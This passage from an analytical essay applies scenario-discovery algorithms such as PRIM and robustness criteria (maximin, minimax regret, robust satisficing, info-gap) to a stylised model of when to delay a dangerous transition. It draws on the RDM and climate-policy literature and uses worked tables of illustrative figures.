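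Ter Horst and colleagues concluded that the oblique tree didn't outperform the older methods and that PRIM is still the algorithm of choice. That conclusion depends heavily on how easy the rules are to understand. On the rectangle, the oblique tree's harmonic mean of coverage and density is 82%, slightly ahead of PRIM (80%) and CART (77%). On the barbell, the oblique tree and CART both score 83%, and PRIM scores 79%. The researchers also picked PRIM's boxes by hand from its trade-off curve, so another choice would have given PRIM different scores. They measured ease of understanding by counting regions and checking whether the limits sloped. Parker, Srinivasan and colleagues instead tested the output of scenario discovery on people in *Evaluating simulation-derived scenarios for effective decision support* (2015).

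The article gives PRIM's and CART's scores for only these two shapes, because the researchers saw no point in taking the oblique tree further. In his earlier thesis, Ter Horst chose HHCART(D) from six oblique trees and also ran it on a model of the European Union's energy system with 46 uncertain inputs. Without a preliminary step to select the important inputs, each split could have involved all 46. Even with that step, the sloping rules were effectively ordinary one-input rules.

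Sloping lines could still work for the delay, since one hand-drawn line scores above 90% on both measures. HHCART(D) tries only a few directions at each split and keeps the one that is best at that step, regardless of later splits. The benchmark is therefore much stronger evidence against this search method than against sloping lines.

### Searching harder and using fewer runs

PRIM makes one cut at a time, so it can miss a good box that a different sequence of cuts would have found. Kwakkel therefore tried an evolutionary algorithm, which starts with many boxes, changes their limits at random, and keeps those that no other box beats on coverage, density and number of conditions together. It found slightly better boxes than an improved way of using PRIM, which runs PRIM on every combination of the inputs that seem to matter (at most 511 searches for nine inputs) and pools the results. However,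 the evolutionary algorithm needed much more computing time. Both methods still produce boxes, so neither helps with the curve in the delay model.

Slow models limit how many runs an analyst can make. *Scenario Discovery via Rule Extraction* (Arzamasov, 2019) proposed a remedy, later called REDS. The analyst fits a random forest, an average of many decision trees, to the available runs. The forest then labels many new points as failures or successes, and PRIM searches those points. In tests on an electrical grid simulation and 32 mathematical functions, the method needed 75% fewer simulation runs on average.

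Arzamasov's explanation starts from the thin slices that PRIM compares. If a slice contains n runs and its true share of failures is μ, the observed share has a variance of μ(1 − μ)/n. With ten runs and a true share of 80%, the typical error is about 13 percentage points, so a stand-in that is usually closer than that will lead to better cuts. With 500 runs, the error is under two points, and the stand-in would have to be very accurate to be worth using.

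The boxes may reflect the random forest's mistakes. If the original runs missed a small pocket of failures, the forest will label all the new points there as successes, and adding a million more won't help. An analyst can guard against this by running the real model at some new points inside and outside the final box.

Torres Lahoz, Azevedo and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario Discovery for Urban Planning*, study whether more vegetation would reduce stress in Copenhagen. They use a stand-in for their model to decide where to run the model next. After each PRIM search, their program picks a new point inside the box or on its edge, adds it to the sample and searches again. Extra runs are most useful near the edges, where they help locate the box's limits.

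They also cite a rule of thumb that, for k inputs, the kth root of the number of runs in the first sample should be at least 1.5 to 3. With four inputs, 81 runs are enough to reach 3. With 46 inputs, reaching even 1.5 would take about 126 million runs, while Kwakkel and Jaxa-Rozen used 20,000 for the energy model. Such a small sample can work only if a few of the inputs cause most of the failures, which is common but not guaranteed.

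### Checking a box

The simplest check is to remove one limit at a time and recompute density and coverage. If a limit is superfluous, removing it hardly changes density. Removing the limit on hazard from the one-box rule in the first table lowers density from 79% to 60% and raises coverage only from 71% to 77%. Removing the limit on risk reduction instead lowers density to 53%, so both limits contribute substantially to the rule's density.

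Chance can easily produce superfluous limits when a model has many inputs. Suppose a box has shrunk to 200 futures, 80% of them failures, and PRIM removes ten at a time. For an input that has no effect, a given slice of ten has about a 3% chance of containing five or fewer failures. Removing such a slice would raise density to at least 81.6%, which might be more than any cut on an input that matters would achieve. With 30 irrelevant inputs there are 60 slices to try, and the chance that at least one has five or fewer failures is about 86%.

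Bryant and Lempert's quasi-p-value tests whether each limit of a box could be due to chance. The analyst removes one limit and notes the density of the wider box, which is the share of its runs that fail. The quasi-p-value is the probability of getting at least as many failures as the original box contains if each of its runs failed at that rate. In the biofuel study, the original box had 67 failures in 87 runs. Without the limit on production cost, the density was 72%. At that rate, 87 runs would produce 67 or more failures about 16% of the time, so the limit could well be due to chance.

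The quasi-p-value overstates the evidence for a limit, because PRIM selected the limit using the same runs. In a very large sample, a low value also doesn't show that the limit matters in practice. For example, a limit that raised density from 79% to 80.5% in a box of 3,500 futures would have a quasi-p-value of about 0.015, but the difference would be too small to matter to any government.

Resampling shows whether a rule depends on particular runs. The analyst repeats the search on random subsets of the data and counts how often each input appears in a box with the same coverage as the original box, and in one with the same density. If the rule is stable, its inputs should appear nearly every time and the others rarely. Kwakkel shows overfitting in the biofuel data, where all nine inputs appeared in at least 80% of the boxes with matching density, including the shift in oil supply, which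 is not part of the final rule. The elasticity of transport demand, which is part of the rule, scored the same as the oil shift for both coverage and density, so resampling couldn't separate them.

A stricter test uses futures that played no part in the search. A lower density in the new sample is a sign of overfitting. Even if a box's true density were 80%, ten futures drawn from it would all fail 11% of the time, and PRIM examines many boxes, which gives it many chances to find such a result. In a new sample of 10,000, the one-box rule would contain about 3,500 futures, and its density should be within about 1.5 points of 79%. With a slow model, the analyst can set aside part of the original runs for the test. The delay model is fast enough to generate a new sample, so the analyst should always run the test.

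The box may also depend on the threshold the analyst chose for failure. If only losses of more than one percentage point count as failures, the one-box rule's coverage rises to 84% and its density falls to about 68%. If only losses of more than five points count, the rule covers every failure, but its density is only 14%.

So in most of the cases the box describes, the delay loses narrowly. The serious losses are all in one corner, with a hazard above 0.57% and risk reduction below 5% a year. A gradual shift like this, with the same inputs and tighter limits, is normal. But if a slightly different threshold brought in different inputs, the original rule would be an unreliable guide to why the delay fails.

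### Drawing the exact boundary

An analyst doesn't need PRIM for the delay model if the uncertain quantities are the hazard, the risk-reduction rate and today's transition risk, because the formula for λ* gives the boundary directly. The analyst can plot the hazard against the risk-reduction rate, with the hazard on the vertical axis, and draw a curve for each of several levels of transition risk. At each level, the delay fails above the curve and succeeds below it. This method requires no sampling and no trade-off between coverage and density. It also shows how close a given future is to the boundary, while a box shows only whether that future is inside it.

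The value of a successful transition, V, can go on the chart as well. If the delay lowers the probability of success, it fails when V is greater than

V* = [(1 − e^(−λT))/λ] / [(1 − p0) − e^(−λT) · (1 − p0·e^(−δT))]

The numerator is the expected number of years lived during the wait, and the denominator is the loss in the probability of success. With a transition risk of 10% falling at 10% a year, V* is about 890 years at a hazard of 0.8% and 330 years at 1%. Four quantities are harder to plot than three, but a few side-by-side charts, each for a different V, would be enough.

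The chart still works for some more complicated models. When V is very large, the comparison test depends on the totals for the whole wait. A hazard that changes every year, or safety progress that comes in bursts, therefore adds inputs to the model but no axes to the chart.

Other additions do make an algorithm useful. Under the regret test, the whole path of the risk matters. A pause might collapse early, and developers might respond by moving abroad or stockpiling hardware. A simulation of those responses could easily have 20 or more inputs and no formula for the boundary. Before relying on PRIM there, an analyst could run the same code with the same sample size on the simple model, adding the extra inputs as noise. If the search can't find the simple model's known boundary, its boxes for the larger model deserve little trust.

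## What a failure map adds to a single robust date

A failure map is a set of boxes or boundary lines that shows the futures in which a policy fails. A government that has to write a date into law might prefer the simplicity of a robust date, which is a delay that gives a reasonable result in most of the futures the analyst has tried. Decision theorists have several rules for choosing one, and an analyst can apply any of them to the same model runs that PRIM searches.

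Suppose the transition risk is 10% today and V is very large. People disagree about whether the background hazard is 0.05% or 0.8% a year, and about whether waiting lowers the transition risk by 10% or 2% a year. These disagreements give four possible futures, which are enough to compare the map with the date. The government could make the transition now or wait three, ten or thirty years.

| Future | Hazard | Risk-reduction rate | Go at once | 3 years | 10 years | 30 years |
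|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05% | 10% | 90.0% | 92.5% | 95.8% | 98.0% |
| B | 0.8% | 2% | 90.0% | 88.4% | 84.8% | 74.3% |
| C | 0.05% | 2% | 90.0% | 90.4% | 91.4% | 93.1% |
| D | 0.8% | 10% | 90.0% | 90.4% | 88.9% | 78.3% |

*Chance of getting through both the wait and the transition. All figures for this example are illustrative arithmetic.*

### Three rules and three dates

The best-worst-case rule, or maximin, chooses the delay whose lowest result is highest. The equal-weight average treats the four futures as equally likely. Minimax regret chooses the delay whose largest regret is smallest, where regret is how far a delay's result falls short of the best of the four delays in the same future.

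| Delay | Worst result | Average result | Largest regret (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go at once | **90.0%** | 90.0% | 8.0 |
| 3 years | 88.4% | **90.4%** | 5.6 |
| 10 years | 84.8% | 90.2% | **5.2** |
| 30 years | 74.3% | 85.9% | 15.7 |

*The best figure in each column is in bold. Regrets come from unrounded results.*

So the government should start the transition at once, wait three years or wait ten, depending on the rule. A minister given only one of these dates could not tell that an analyst could have defended the other two just as easily. Nor would the minister learn the reason for the date, which differs in each case.

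The worst-case rule depends entirely on future B, where the hazard is high and safety progress is slow. Although it is the most cautious of the three rules, here it selects the immediate launch of a dangerous technology. The analyst let the hazard vary but fixed the transition risk at 10%, so only waiting can turn out badly. If today's transition risk might instead be 40%, the worst result would be 60.0% for launching immediately and 62.1% for the ten-year delay. The rule would then select the ten-year delay, because its worst result would be the best of the four.

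Minimax regret depends on two futures, A and B. Short delays do badly in A, where a long wait would have removed nearly all the risk, and long delays do badly in B. The selected delay is sensitive to the hazard rate. If the higher hazard were 1% a year instead of 0.8%, the largest regret of the ten-year delay would rise to 6.9 points and the rule would select three years.

The average uses all four futures, but its values for three years and ten years differ by only 0.2 points. It also gives the higher hazard a probability of 50%. Few people would defend that figure for humanity as a whole, since the forecasts by Ord, the tournament and the 2026 survey all left a background hazard below 0.1% a year.

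### Which disagreement matters

Compared with going at once, the ten-year delay succeeds in A and C and fails in B and D. B and D both have the higher hazard, but safety progress is fast in one and slow in the other. If people agreed on the hazard, they would know whether a ten-year delay is better than going at once, even if they disagreed about how fast safety research would progress.

The people in the example can ignore the rate of safety progress only because one side's hazard is below 0.20% a year and the other's is above 0.68%. These are the break-even hazards for a ten-year delay if the transition risk falls at 2% a year and 10% a year, respectively. Between them, the rate of progress determines whether the delay passes. At a hazard of 0.5% a year, for instance, the delay passes with fast progress, succeeding 91.6% of the time, but fails with slow progress, succeeding 87.3% of the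 time.

The map also makes it possible to calculate how confident the government would have to be. Suppose it gives even odds to the two rates of safety progress. If the hazard is low, waiting ten years raises the chance of success by an average of 3.60 points. If the hazard is high, waiting lowers it by an average of 3.17 points. With q as the probability of the high hazard, the delay is better than going at once as long as

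3.60(1 − q) > 3.17q

which means q must be below about 53%.

While the hazard is unknown, though, this threshold depends strongly on the rate of safety progress. Someone certain that the risk falls by 10% a year should prefer the ten-year delay unless the high hazard is more than 84% likely. For someone certain of 2% a year, the limit is 21%. With even odds on everything, learning the hazard before choosing between a ten-year delay and no delay would raise the expected chance of success by 1.6 points. Learning the rate of safety progress would raise it by 1.0 point, or by nothing if the government already knew the hazard. So it is better to investigate the hazard first, but research on the rate of safety progress would still be useful until the hazard is known.

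The 53% threshold also assumes that the hazard and the rate of progress are independent, but a link between them would change it little. If a dangerous world always had slow progress and a safe one fast progress, only A and B would be possible, and the threshold would still be 53%. If danger always came with fast progress, only C and D would be possible, and the threshold would be 56%. The delay would also matter much less in that case, gaining or losing little more than a point.

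Lempert and colleagues describe the purpose of such an analysis as finding out what people would have to believe in order to reject one option and choose another. The same calculation for all four delays gives a small map of beliefs:

| Probability of the high hazard | Best of the four delays |
|---|---|
| Below 16% | 30 years |
| 16% to 45% | 10 years |
| 45% to 71% | 3 years |
| Above 71% | Go at once |

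*With even odds on the two rates of safety progress, whatever the hazard.*

Two officials who put the chance of the high hazard at 20% and 40% can stop arguing about it, since both should choose a ten-year delay. If they put it at 10% and 80%, the first should wait thirty years and the second should start the transition at once, but they would at least know which of their disagreements led to the different choices.

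RAND's water planning work in Southern California offers some evidence that mapping where a plan fails helps in practice. Lempert and colleagues report that the analysis helped a regional agency build support for its plan, even among ratepayers who doubted climate change. This is their assessment of their own work, and it doesn't show what the ratepayers would have accepted without the analysis. The result is still plausible, because a person can agree that a plan fails in a dry future without believing that one is coming.

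Maps of beliefs are also older than scenario discovery. In 2000, David Robalino and Robert Lempert compared a carbon tax with a combination of taxes and technology subsidies. *Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2022) describes how Robalino and Lempert plotted the better policy against two probabilities, one for severe climate damage and one for an economy that departs from standard assumptions about learning and returns to scale. The combination was preferable when both probabilities were moderate or large. A legislator could use that chart to see which policy was better given their own estimates of the two probabilities.

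### What the map leaves open

A failure map leaves the choice of policy to the decision-makers. In a 2006 passage that Mogensen and Thorstad quote, Lempert and three co-authors wrote that RDM "does not determine the best strategy". RDM reduces a complicated problem to a few trade-offs for decision-makers to weigh. In the example, the map shows that ten years gains 5.8 points in future A and loses 5.2 in future B, and the government has to decide whether to accept that gamble.

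The map also doesn't show how likely the failures are. The ten-year delay fails in two of the four futures only because the analyst chose two futures at each hazard.

Each map also applies to only one policy. The three-year delay fails against going at once only in future B, where high hazard and slow progress occur together. Its break-even hazard is 0.21% with slow progress and 0.95% with fast progress, so at a hazard of 0.8% the rate of progress determines whether it fails. A government that had studied only the ten-year map would conclude that it could ignore safety progress once it knew the hazard, which would be wrong for a three-year delay.

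Eker and Kwakkel (2018), in *Including robustness considerations in the search phase of Many-Objective Robust Decision Making*, warn about a related mistake made by some analysts, who use one policy's failures to choose the futures in which a computer searches for better policies. Different policies can fail in very different futures, so this search may overlook some highly robust options. Eker and Kwakkel also criticise the common practice of designing every candidate policy for a single reference future, which can miss a policy that does slightly worse in that future but better across the rest.

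The ten-year delay is a policy of this kind. Optimising for one future at a time gives thirty years for A, no delay for B, about seventy years for C and three years for D. It never gives ten, although ten has the smallest maximum regret of the four delays in the table. An analyst therefore has to add compromise delays to the list and make a separate map for each one the government might adopt.

### Robust satisficing and expected value

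The map doesn't determine which policy to choose, so the government needs a separate principle for acting on it. RDM researchers often recommend robust satisficing, which means choosing a policy that gives an acceptable result across a wide range of futures. Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso (2011), in *What Makes A Good Decision?*, propose it as an alternative to maximising expected value under severe uncertainty. The decision-maker first decides what result is good enough, then looks for the option that achieves it under the widest set of circumstances.

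The philosopher John Broome takes the opposite view of climate policy. He accepts that the evidence doesn't single out one set of probabilities, but thinks governments should still make their best guess and maximise expected value. Mogensen and Thorstad think the appeal of robustness comes mainly from the worry that a policy that is best on a government's best guess may be terrible on other probabilities that the evidence doesn't exclude.

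Suppose a government's best guess is a 10% chance of the high hazard. Waiting thirty years then gives the highest expected chance of success, 93.6%, compared with 92.9% for waiting ten. But if the right probability was 50%, waiting thirty years would give only 85.9%, and waiting ten would give 90.2%. Choosing thirty years therefore risks losing 4.3 percentage points to gain 0.7. Most people would probably choose ten years, which looks like a case for robustness over expected value.

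But a defender of expected value can reach the same answer. If the government takes the 50% figure seriously, its real probability is above 10%. By the table of beliefs, ten years becomes the best choice once the overall probability passes 16%, which only requires giving the 50% view a weight of about one in seven. On this account, the mistake was to report a best guess and then forget the doubts about it.

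The break-even probability gives the defender another argument. If the odds of safety progress are even, a government that waits ten years instead of going at once acts as if the probability of the high hazard were below 53%. It can refuse to name a probability, but it still has to make a judgement about one to choose between the two options. This argument seems right, and it would be misleading to present a failure map as a way of deciding without probabilities.

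The map can make the judgement easier, because the government has to decide only whether the probability of the high hazard is above or below 53%. It can often do that without knowing whether the probability is 20% or 40%. *How Should Robustness Be Defined for Water Systems Planning under Change?* (Herman, Reed and colleagues, 2015) describes the same approach in water planning, where analysts have moved towards finding the vulnerable scenarios first and assigning likelihoods afterwards.

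The judgement remains hard if the plausible probabilities lie on both sides of a threshold. Suppose the evidence supports anything from 30% to 60%. Philosophers have proposed several rules for such cases:

- A liberal rule permits any option that is best for at least one probability in the range, so both three and ten years are allowed.
- A conservative rule permits only an option that is best for all of them, and there isn't one.
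- Another rule compares the options by their lowest expected result within the range. This favours three years, with 90.2% at the 60% end.

Mogensen and Thorstad object that such rules give too much weight to one or two probabilities. The last rule, for example, ignores how well the ten-year delay does over the lower half of the range. They think it matters how much of the range a policy does well over, and robust satisficing takes that into account.

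### Whether counting futures brings probabilities back

Measuring how much of a range a policy covers can hide assumptions about probability and value. In 1972, Jonathan Rosenhead and two colleagues proposed an early measure of robustness based on the share of possible long-run outcomes that are acceptable. As Mogensen and Thorstad point out, Rosenhead and his colleagues recognised that this amounts to treating all the outcomes as equally likely and valuing acceptable ones at 1 and the rest at 0. An analyst who prefers a delay because it succeeds in 70% of the sampled futures makes much the same assumptions, even if the report never mentions probability.

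Considering a range of probabilities instead of a range of futures doesn't obviously help. Suppose the government regards every probability of the high hazard from 0 to 100% as equally likely to be correct. Then, by an argument of the statistician Leonard Savage, its overall probability is the average, 50%. The three-year delay has the highest expected chance of success at that probability, so the government can choose it without a separate theory of robustness.

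Mogensen and Thorstad suggest a possible way to avoid this problem. Some philosophers, including James Joyce, hold that we should respond to incomplete evidence with an imprecise opinion, represented by the whole range. On this view, no single figure in the range is correct, so measuring part of the range is different from calculating the probability that the truth lies there. A robust satisficer could therefore say that a policy does well over most of the range without implying anything about how likely that part is.

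They are unsure how persuasive this is, partly because RDM researchers often describe probabilities as unknown, which suggests a correct figure exists. The defence also fails when the analyst counts futures instead of using probabilities, as most RDM studies do. Exactly one future will happen, so a measure that gives every future equal weight behaves just like a probability.

The objection is strong against a robustness score but much weaker against a boundary such as the break-even hazard, which stays the same however the analyst weights the futures.

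### Good enough or best

A government could seek robustness without satisficing, by looking for the delay that is *best* over the widest range of beliefs instead of the one that is acceptable over the widest range. Martin Starr proposed such a rule, the domain criterion, in the 1960s, and RDM researchers cite it as an inspiration. Mogensen and Thorstad ask why those researchers still prefer to satisfice, and they find a possible reason in voting theory.

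They treat every admissible set of probabilities as a voter. Under Starr's rule, each voter names one favourite, so similar candidates can split the vote. In their example, 60% of voters prefer a combined tax and subsidy to a tax alone. If the ballot offers two versions of the combination, the 60% may divide evenly between them, and the tax then wins with 40%.

The same thing happens with delays. Suppose the government scores each delay by the share of probabilities of the high hazard, from 0 to 100%, for which it has the best expected result. By the table of beliefs, ten years scores highest at about 30%, just ahead of going at once at 29%. If a five-year delay is added to the options, it scores 15%, drawn from the shares of both three years and ten. Ten years drops to 25%, so the government would switch from a ten-year delay to going at once only because a five-year option was added.

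Robust satisficing resembles approval voting, in which people vote for every candidate they find acceptable. If the standard is fixed, such as a 91% chance of success, adding a candidate can't change whether the others meet it. A ten-year delay meets that standard for probabilities of the high hazard up to 38%, a wider range than any of the other three delays. A five-year delay would meet it up to 36%, so if it were added, ten years would still have the widest range.

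The hard part is choosing the standard. The table shows how much of the range from 0 to 100% is acceptable for each delay under four standards.

| Required chance of success | Go at once | 3 years | 10 years | 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | **100%** | 71% | 53% | 29% |
| 90.5% | 0% | **47%** | 46% | 26% |
| 91% | 0% | 22% | **38%** | 24% |
| 93% | 0% | 0% | 9% | **13%** |

*Share of possible probabilities of the high hazard at which each delay meets the standard, with even odds on safety progress. The widest range in each row is in bold.*

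As the standard rises from 90% to 93%, each of the four delays wins in turn. Long waits do better under a demanding standard because only they can achieve a very high chance of success, even if they do so under few beliefs. No technical argument can settle whether 90% or 91% is good enough when failure means a catastrophe, and anyone who knew the table could choose a standard that gives the delay they want. Analysts who use robust satisficing should therefore publish the results for several standards.

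RDM researchers usually define an acceptable result by its regret rather than by a fixed standard. Mogensen and Thorstad reject this practice because regret depends on which other options are available. The delay example supports them. Minimax regret selected the ten-year delay from the original four. If the government removes the thirty-year delay from the list, the results of the other three stay the same, but the best available result in future A drops from 98.0% to 95.8%. This lowers the three-year delay's largest regret from 5.6 points to 3.4, so minimax regret now selects three years.

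Lempert, Popper and Bankes defended regret in 2003 by arguing that decision-makers want choices that won't look foolish in hindsight compared with the alternatives. When the choice is how long to delay, an analyst can also remove most of the arbitrariness by considering every possible length. The smallest maximum regret is then about 3.5 points, for a wait of six years and eight months. The objection is more serious when a legislature must choose among a few bills, because someone could change which of them wins by drafting another.

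Mogensen and Thorstad give another reason for a fixed standard when the danger is global. If a runaway greenhouse effect made the planet uninhabitable, people would call it a catastrophe even if they discovered at the same time that nobody could have prevented it, yet its regret would be zero. The target test has the drawback of counting futures that no delay could have saved, but this doesn't matter when the government compares delays, because those futures count against all of them equally.

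None of this shows that robust satisficing leads governments to better decisions. Lempert and colleagues wrote in 2006 that the benefits of RDM would ultimately need empirical testing. Mogensen and Thorstad reply that the results aren't available yet for policies whose effects unfold over many decades, and that the existing studies look at how people use and perceive the tools. The case for robust satisficing must therefore rest largely on whether its principles seem reasonable, as must the case for expected value when the probabilities are guesses.

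### How often the measures disagree

The three rules may give different answers in the delay example only because its four futures were carefully chosen. Studies of water systems also find such differences, though not between all measures. According to a later review, Herman and colleagues compared two measures based on regret with two based on satisficing and found that the choice of measure could significantly change which option came out best. The two regret measures tended to give similar results.

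That review, *Robustness Metrics* by McPhail, Maier and colleagues (2018), compares eleven measures and traces their differences to three choices. The first is whether to use each result as it stands, convert it to regret, or record only whether it meets a standard. The second is which futures to count, from only the worst one to all of them. The third is how to combine the results into one number.

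McPhail and colleagues then tested the measures on three cases. The first had 72 plans for expanding the water supply of southern Adelaide, in Australia, across 125 futures. The second had 19 ways of operating Lake Como in Italy across 28 climate futures, judged separately on flooding and irrigation. The third had 11 flood protection plans for the Waas, an imaginary river based on part of the Rhine delta, across 3,000 futures. For every pair of plans, they checked whether two measures put the same plan ahead. The results for the three rules used above were:

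| Rules compared | Adelaide, supply | Como, flooding | Como, irrigation | Waas, damage | Waas, casualties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case and average | 41% | 95% | 90% | 98% | 100% |
| Worst case and largest regret | 46% | 98% | 90% | 98% | 89% |
| Average and largest regret | 95% | 95% | 94% | 100% | 89% |

*Share of pairs of plans that both rules rank in the same order.*

Outside Adelaide, the three rules agreed on about nine pairs in ten or more. In Adelaide, the worst-case rule agreed less often with the other two because many plans had a reliability of zero in their worst future, meaning that supply fell short of demand in every year. The worst-case rule couldn't separate those plans, while the other rules could. Much of the apparent conflict there may therefore be ties rather than opposite recommendations.

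The measures produce more conflicting rankings for the delays than for most of these water plans. Of the six pairs that can be formed from the four delays, the worst-case rule and the average give the same order for four, the worst-case rule and largest regret for three, and the average and largest regret for five. McPhail and colleagues explain that the measures will rank two plans the same way if one beats the other in every future, and that rankings conflict when the better plan changes from one future to the next. The better delay changes often, because the long waits that do best at a low hazard do worst at a high one. A government choosing a delay should therefore expect the measure it uses to affect its choice.

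They also suggest choosing a measure to suit the decision. If failure would be severe, as when a city runs out of water, they recommend measures that concentrate on the more extreme futures. Applying that advice mechanically to a dangerous transition leads to the worst-case rule, under which the government in the four-future example would go at once. A government that wants to be cautious first has to check that the extreme futures include some in which the transition itself is very dangerous.

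All three rules rank the thirty-year delay last, but it would rank first if the government instead counted the futures in which each delay does best, because it is the best of the four in both low-hazard futures. Its failure map shows why the rankings differ. Compared with going at once, the thirty-year delay gains 3 to 8 points at the low hazard and loses 12 to 16 at the high one.

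## What studies of similar decisions found

The most similar problem in published studies is climate policy. A government decides how fast to cut emissions while the danger grows, and there may be a threshold beyond which the damage is irreversible. Researchers have modeled this decision across thousands of futures, and in one case millions. Some of these studies led to a different policy, but the best documented change came from a new goal, not from a search for failure regions.

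### Thresholds that nobody can locate

*Managing the Risk of Uncertain Threshold Responses* (Lempert and Collins, 2007) used a simple computer model of a lake to compare maximising expected utility, following the precautionary principle and choosing a robust policy. The lake can abruptly turn eutrophic (choked with algae) if pollution rises above a level the decision-maker doesn't know. Choosing a robust policy here meant giving up a little optimal performance to depend less on the assumptions.

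In *What are robust strategies in the face of uncertain climate threshold responses?*, McInerney, Lempert and Keller (2012) found that the robust policies did better under two conditions. The first is deep uncertainty about a possible catastrophe, which the delay problem certainly has. The second is a wide enough choice of policies for one of them to be robust. A debate that considers only acting now or waiting a generation is unlikely to meet this second condition. In the earlier example with four futures, a government that could only go at once or wait thirty years would face a largest regret of at least 8.0 points, compared with 5.2 if it could also wait three or ten years.

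McInerney and colleagues then studied a more realistic threshold. They took DICE, a widely used model that balances the cost of cutting emissions against the damage from warming, and added a possible shutdown of the Atlantic overturning circulation, the currents that carry warm water north. They assumed a 50% chance that the circulation is sensitive to warming. If it is, it shuts down irreversibly once carbon dioxide passes a critical level, and the world loses some of its economic output from then on. The average loss is 1.5%, with a small chance of a much larger one.

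They created 2,662 futures by combining eleven values for each of three inputs with the two possibilities for the circulation. The inputs were the economic loss from a shutdown, the initial trend in emissions per unit of output, and climate sensitivity (the warming that follows a doubling of carbon dioxide). The policy was an abatement path, the percentage of emissions that the world cuts in each period.

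Adding the threshold for a possible catastrophe barely changed the policy with the highest expected utility. With every input at its central value, the best path never reached the threshold during the modelled period. Uncertainty about the inputs raised abatement by only a few percentage points by 2100.

Changing the goal changed the policy much more. Maximising expected utility led to abatement of about 15% in 2015 and 40% in 2100. Maximising the average result in the worst 1% of futures, about 27 of the 2,662, led to more than 20% in 2015 and about 80% in 2100. Some policies between these extremes greatly improved the worst results and lowered the average result only slightly. Near the cautious extreme, a small further gain in the worst cases came with a large loss on average.

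The researchers in this study plotted the results against one input at a time and found that high climate sensitivity was the main cause of the worst futures. The policy with the highest expected utility did best of all the policies when climate sensitivity was low and worst when it was high, much as the thirty-year delay and the shorter delays swap rank when the hazard rises. The researchers didn't search for boxes or use a failure map to revise a policy, and they explicitly left the choice of goal to the decision-maker.

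They averaged the worst 1% of futures instead of using the single worst one because two of their inputs had no clear upper limit. Larger samples would keep finding worse futures, so a policy chosen for the single worst one would depend on the sample size. In the delay model, the analyst sets a maximum for the hazard, so the worst future approaches a limit as the sample grows, but that limit depends on the analyst's choice.

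### Which way caution points

In the climate model, putting more weight on the worst cases led to more abatement. In the four-future example, the worst-case rule favoured launching at once. A government that ranks the four delays by a weighted average of their mean and worst results would also launch at once if the worst result gets more than about 22% of the weight.

McInerney and colleagues also measured robustness by how little a policy's expected result changes as one uncertain input moves across its range. The table shows this measure for delays.

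| Policy | Hazard rises from 0 to 1% a year | Transition risk rises from 0 to 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Go at once | 0 points | 40 points |
| Wait 10 years | 9 points | 14 points |
| Wait 30 years | 26 points | 2 points |

*Fall in the chance of success, for very large V and a transition risk that falls at 10% a year. The first column holds today's transition risk at 10%, and the second holds the hazard at 0.5% a year. Illustrative arithmetic.*

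In the climate study, the outcomes of the more cautious policies varied less with both climate sensitivity and the damage from a shutdown, so those policies could be called "robust" without naming either quantity. By contrast, going at once is perfectly robust to the background hazard but extremely sensitive to the transition risk, and the thirty-year delay is the reverse. Calling a delay "robust" therefore means little unless the analyst says which quantity it is robust to.

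In the climate study, McInerney and colleagues also estimated the value of learning in 2075 whether the circulation is sensitive to warming. The information was worth little to a decision-maker who maximised expected utility, because the threshold had hardly affected that policy. It was also worth little to one who cared only about the worst 1% of futures. High climate sensitivity causes those futures whether or not the circulation shuts down, so abatement would stay high either way.

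For a decision-maker in between, the discovery was worth around 20% of the world's 2005 output, or about $12 trillion at the researchers' conversion rate, because that person would cut emissions faster after bad news and more slowly after good news. The researchers admit that nobody would learn the answer overnight, so the figure is only a rough guide. The reason for the difference also applies to delays, where research is worth paying for when its result would change the date. A government in the four-future example therefore gains nothing from studying safety progress once it knows the hazard.

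### Starting from an estimate

*Robust Climate Policies Under Uncertainty* (Hall, Lempert and colleagues, 2012) compared RDM with a rival method, info-gap analysis, on paths for greenhouse gas emissions. Yakov Ben-Haim, who also co-wrote the earlier defence of robust satisficing, developed info-gap. It starts from a best estimate of the uncertain quantities and measures how far wrong that estimate could be before a policy gives an unacceptable result. The most robust policy is the one that stays acceptable under the largest error.

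A draft of the comparison reported that the two methods led to similar but not identical recommendations. The methods differ in the order of their steps, how they treat gains and losses, and how they use imprecise probabilities. The similarity is mildly reassuring because a recommendation reached by different methods is less likely to be a product of the method. But the evidence is limited because both analyses used the same climate model.

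Moshe Sniedovich, a persistent and often scathing critic of info-gap, attacked the draft in *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory* (2011). His main objection is that the method tests a policy only in the neighbourhood of an estimate. If the uncertainty is as severe as the method's supporters claim, the estimate may be little better than a guess, and the truth could lie far outside that neighbourhood. The draft compared four policies over 2,662 sets of values, so the researchers could simply have checked every policy against every set. He also complained that he couldn't reproduce the draft's results because it didn't specify the function behind them.

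The objection to the local test is a good one where people disagree about the estimate itself. If a transition risk of 10% falls at 10% a year, a ten-year delay becomes worse than going at once when the hazard exceeds 0.68% a year. An analyst who starts from an estimate of 0.05% would find that the hazard could be almost 14 times higher before the delay failed, while one who starts from 0.8% would find that the delay fails even if the estimate is exactly right.

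Info-gap is still useful to someone who has an estimate. An official who estimates 0.05% learns from it that even a large error wouldn't matter, and that margin is easier to grasp than a box. But the official should read the margin off the map after the analyst has drawn it, so that colleagues with other estimates can read off theirs.

### How late is too late

Jonathan Lamontagne, Patrick Reed and colleagues came closest to testing a delay directly. They adapted a climate model and ran it over more than five million scenarios, varying factors including population, economic growth, technology and the climate's response. According to Tufts University's *Few pathways to an acceptable climate future without immediate action* (2019), a scenario counted as tolerable if warming stayed within 2°C by 2100, and few scenarios met that limit. One way to meet it was to reach carbon-neutral energy production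 by 2030 and be lucky enough that climate sensitivity was low.

*Achieving Tolerable Climate*, Future Hindsight's page for an interview with Lamontagne, reports that the world must reach net zero emissions by 2030 to have at least a 50% chance of a future that is tolerable for both the climate and the economy. If climate sensitivity is high, that chance may already be gone.

Like other target tests, this one has a weakness when applied to delay, because some futures fail whatever the government does. Varying the date helps to separate scenarios where the world meets the target only if it acts early from those where it is already too late. Only the first group is useful for deciding when to act. The study went beyond explaining an optimal path by giving governments a deadline and a reason to hurry, but the published accounts don't describe anyone repairing a proposed policy.

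For a dangerous transition, too, an analyst can ask how long people can wait before they would have been better off going immediately. The answer depends on the hazard and on progress on safety.

| Background hazard per year | Transition risk falls 10% a year | Transition risk falls 2% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 105 years | 88 years |
| 0.2% | 52 years | 10 years |
| 0.5% | 18 years | No delay |
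| 0.8% | 6 years | No delay |
| 1% | 2 years | No delay |

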